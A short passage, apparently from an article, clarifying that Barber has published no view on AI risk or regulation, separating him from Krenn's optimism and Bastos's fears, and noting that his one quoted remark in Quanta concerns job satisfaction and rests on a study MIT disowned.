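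Barber doesn't appear to have published an opinion on AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI. Krenn's optimism and Bastos's fears are their own. The closest he comes to a verdict in the Quanta article is a remark that "doing more and doing it faster isn't everything". That remark is about job satisfaction, and he based it on the study that MIT disowned.
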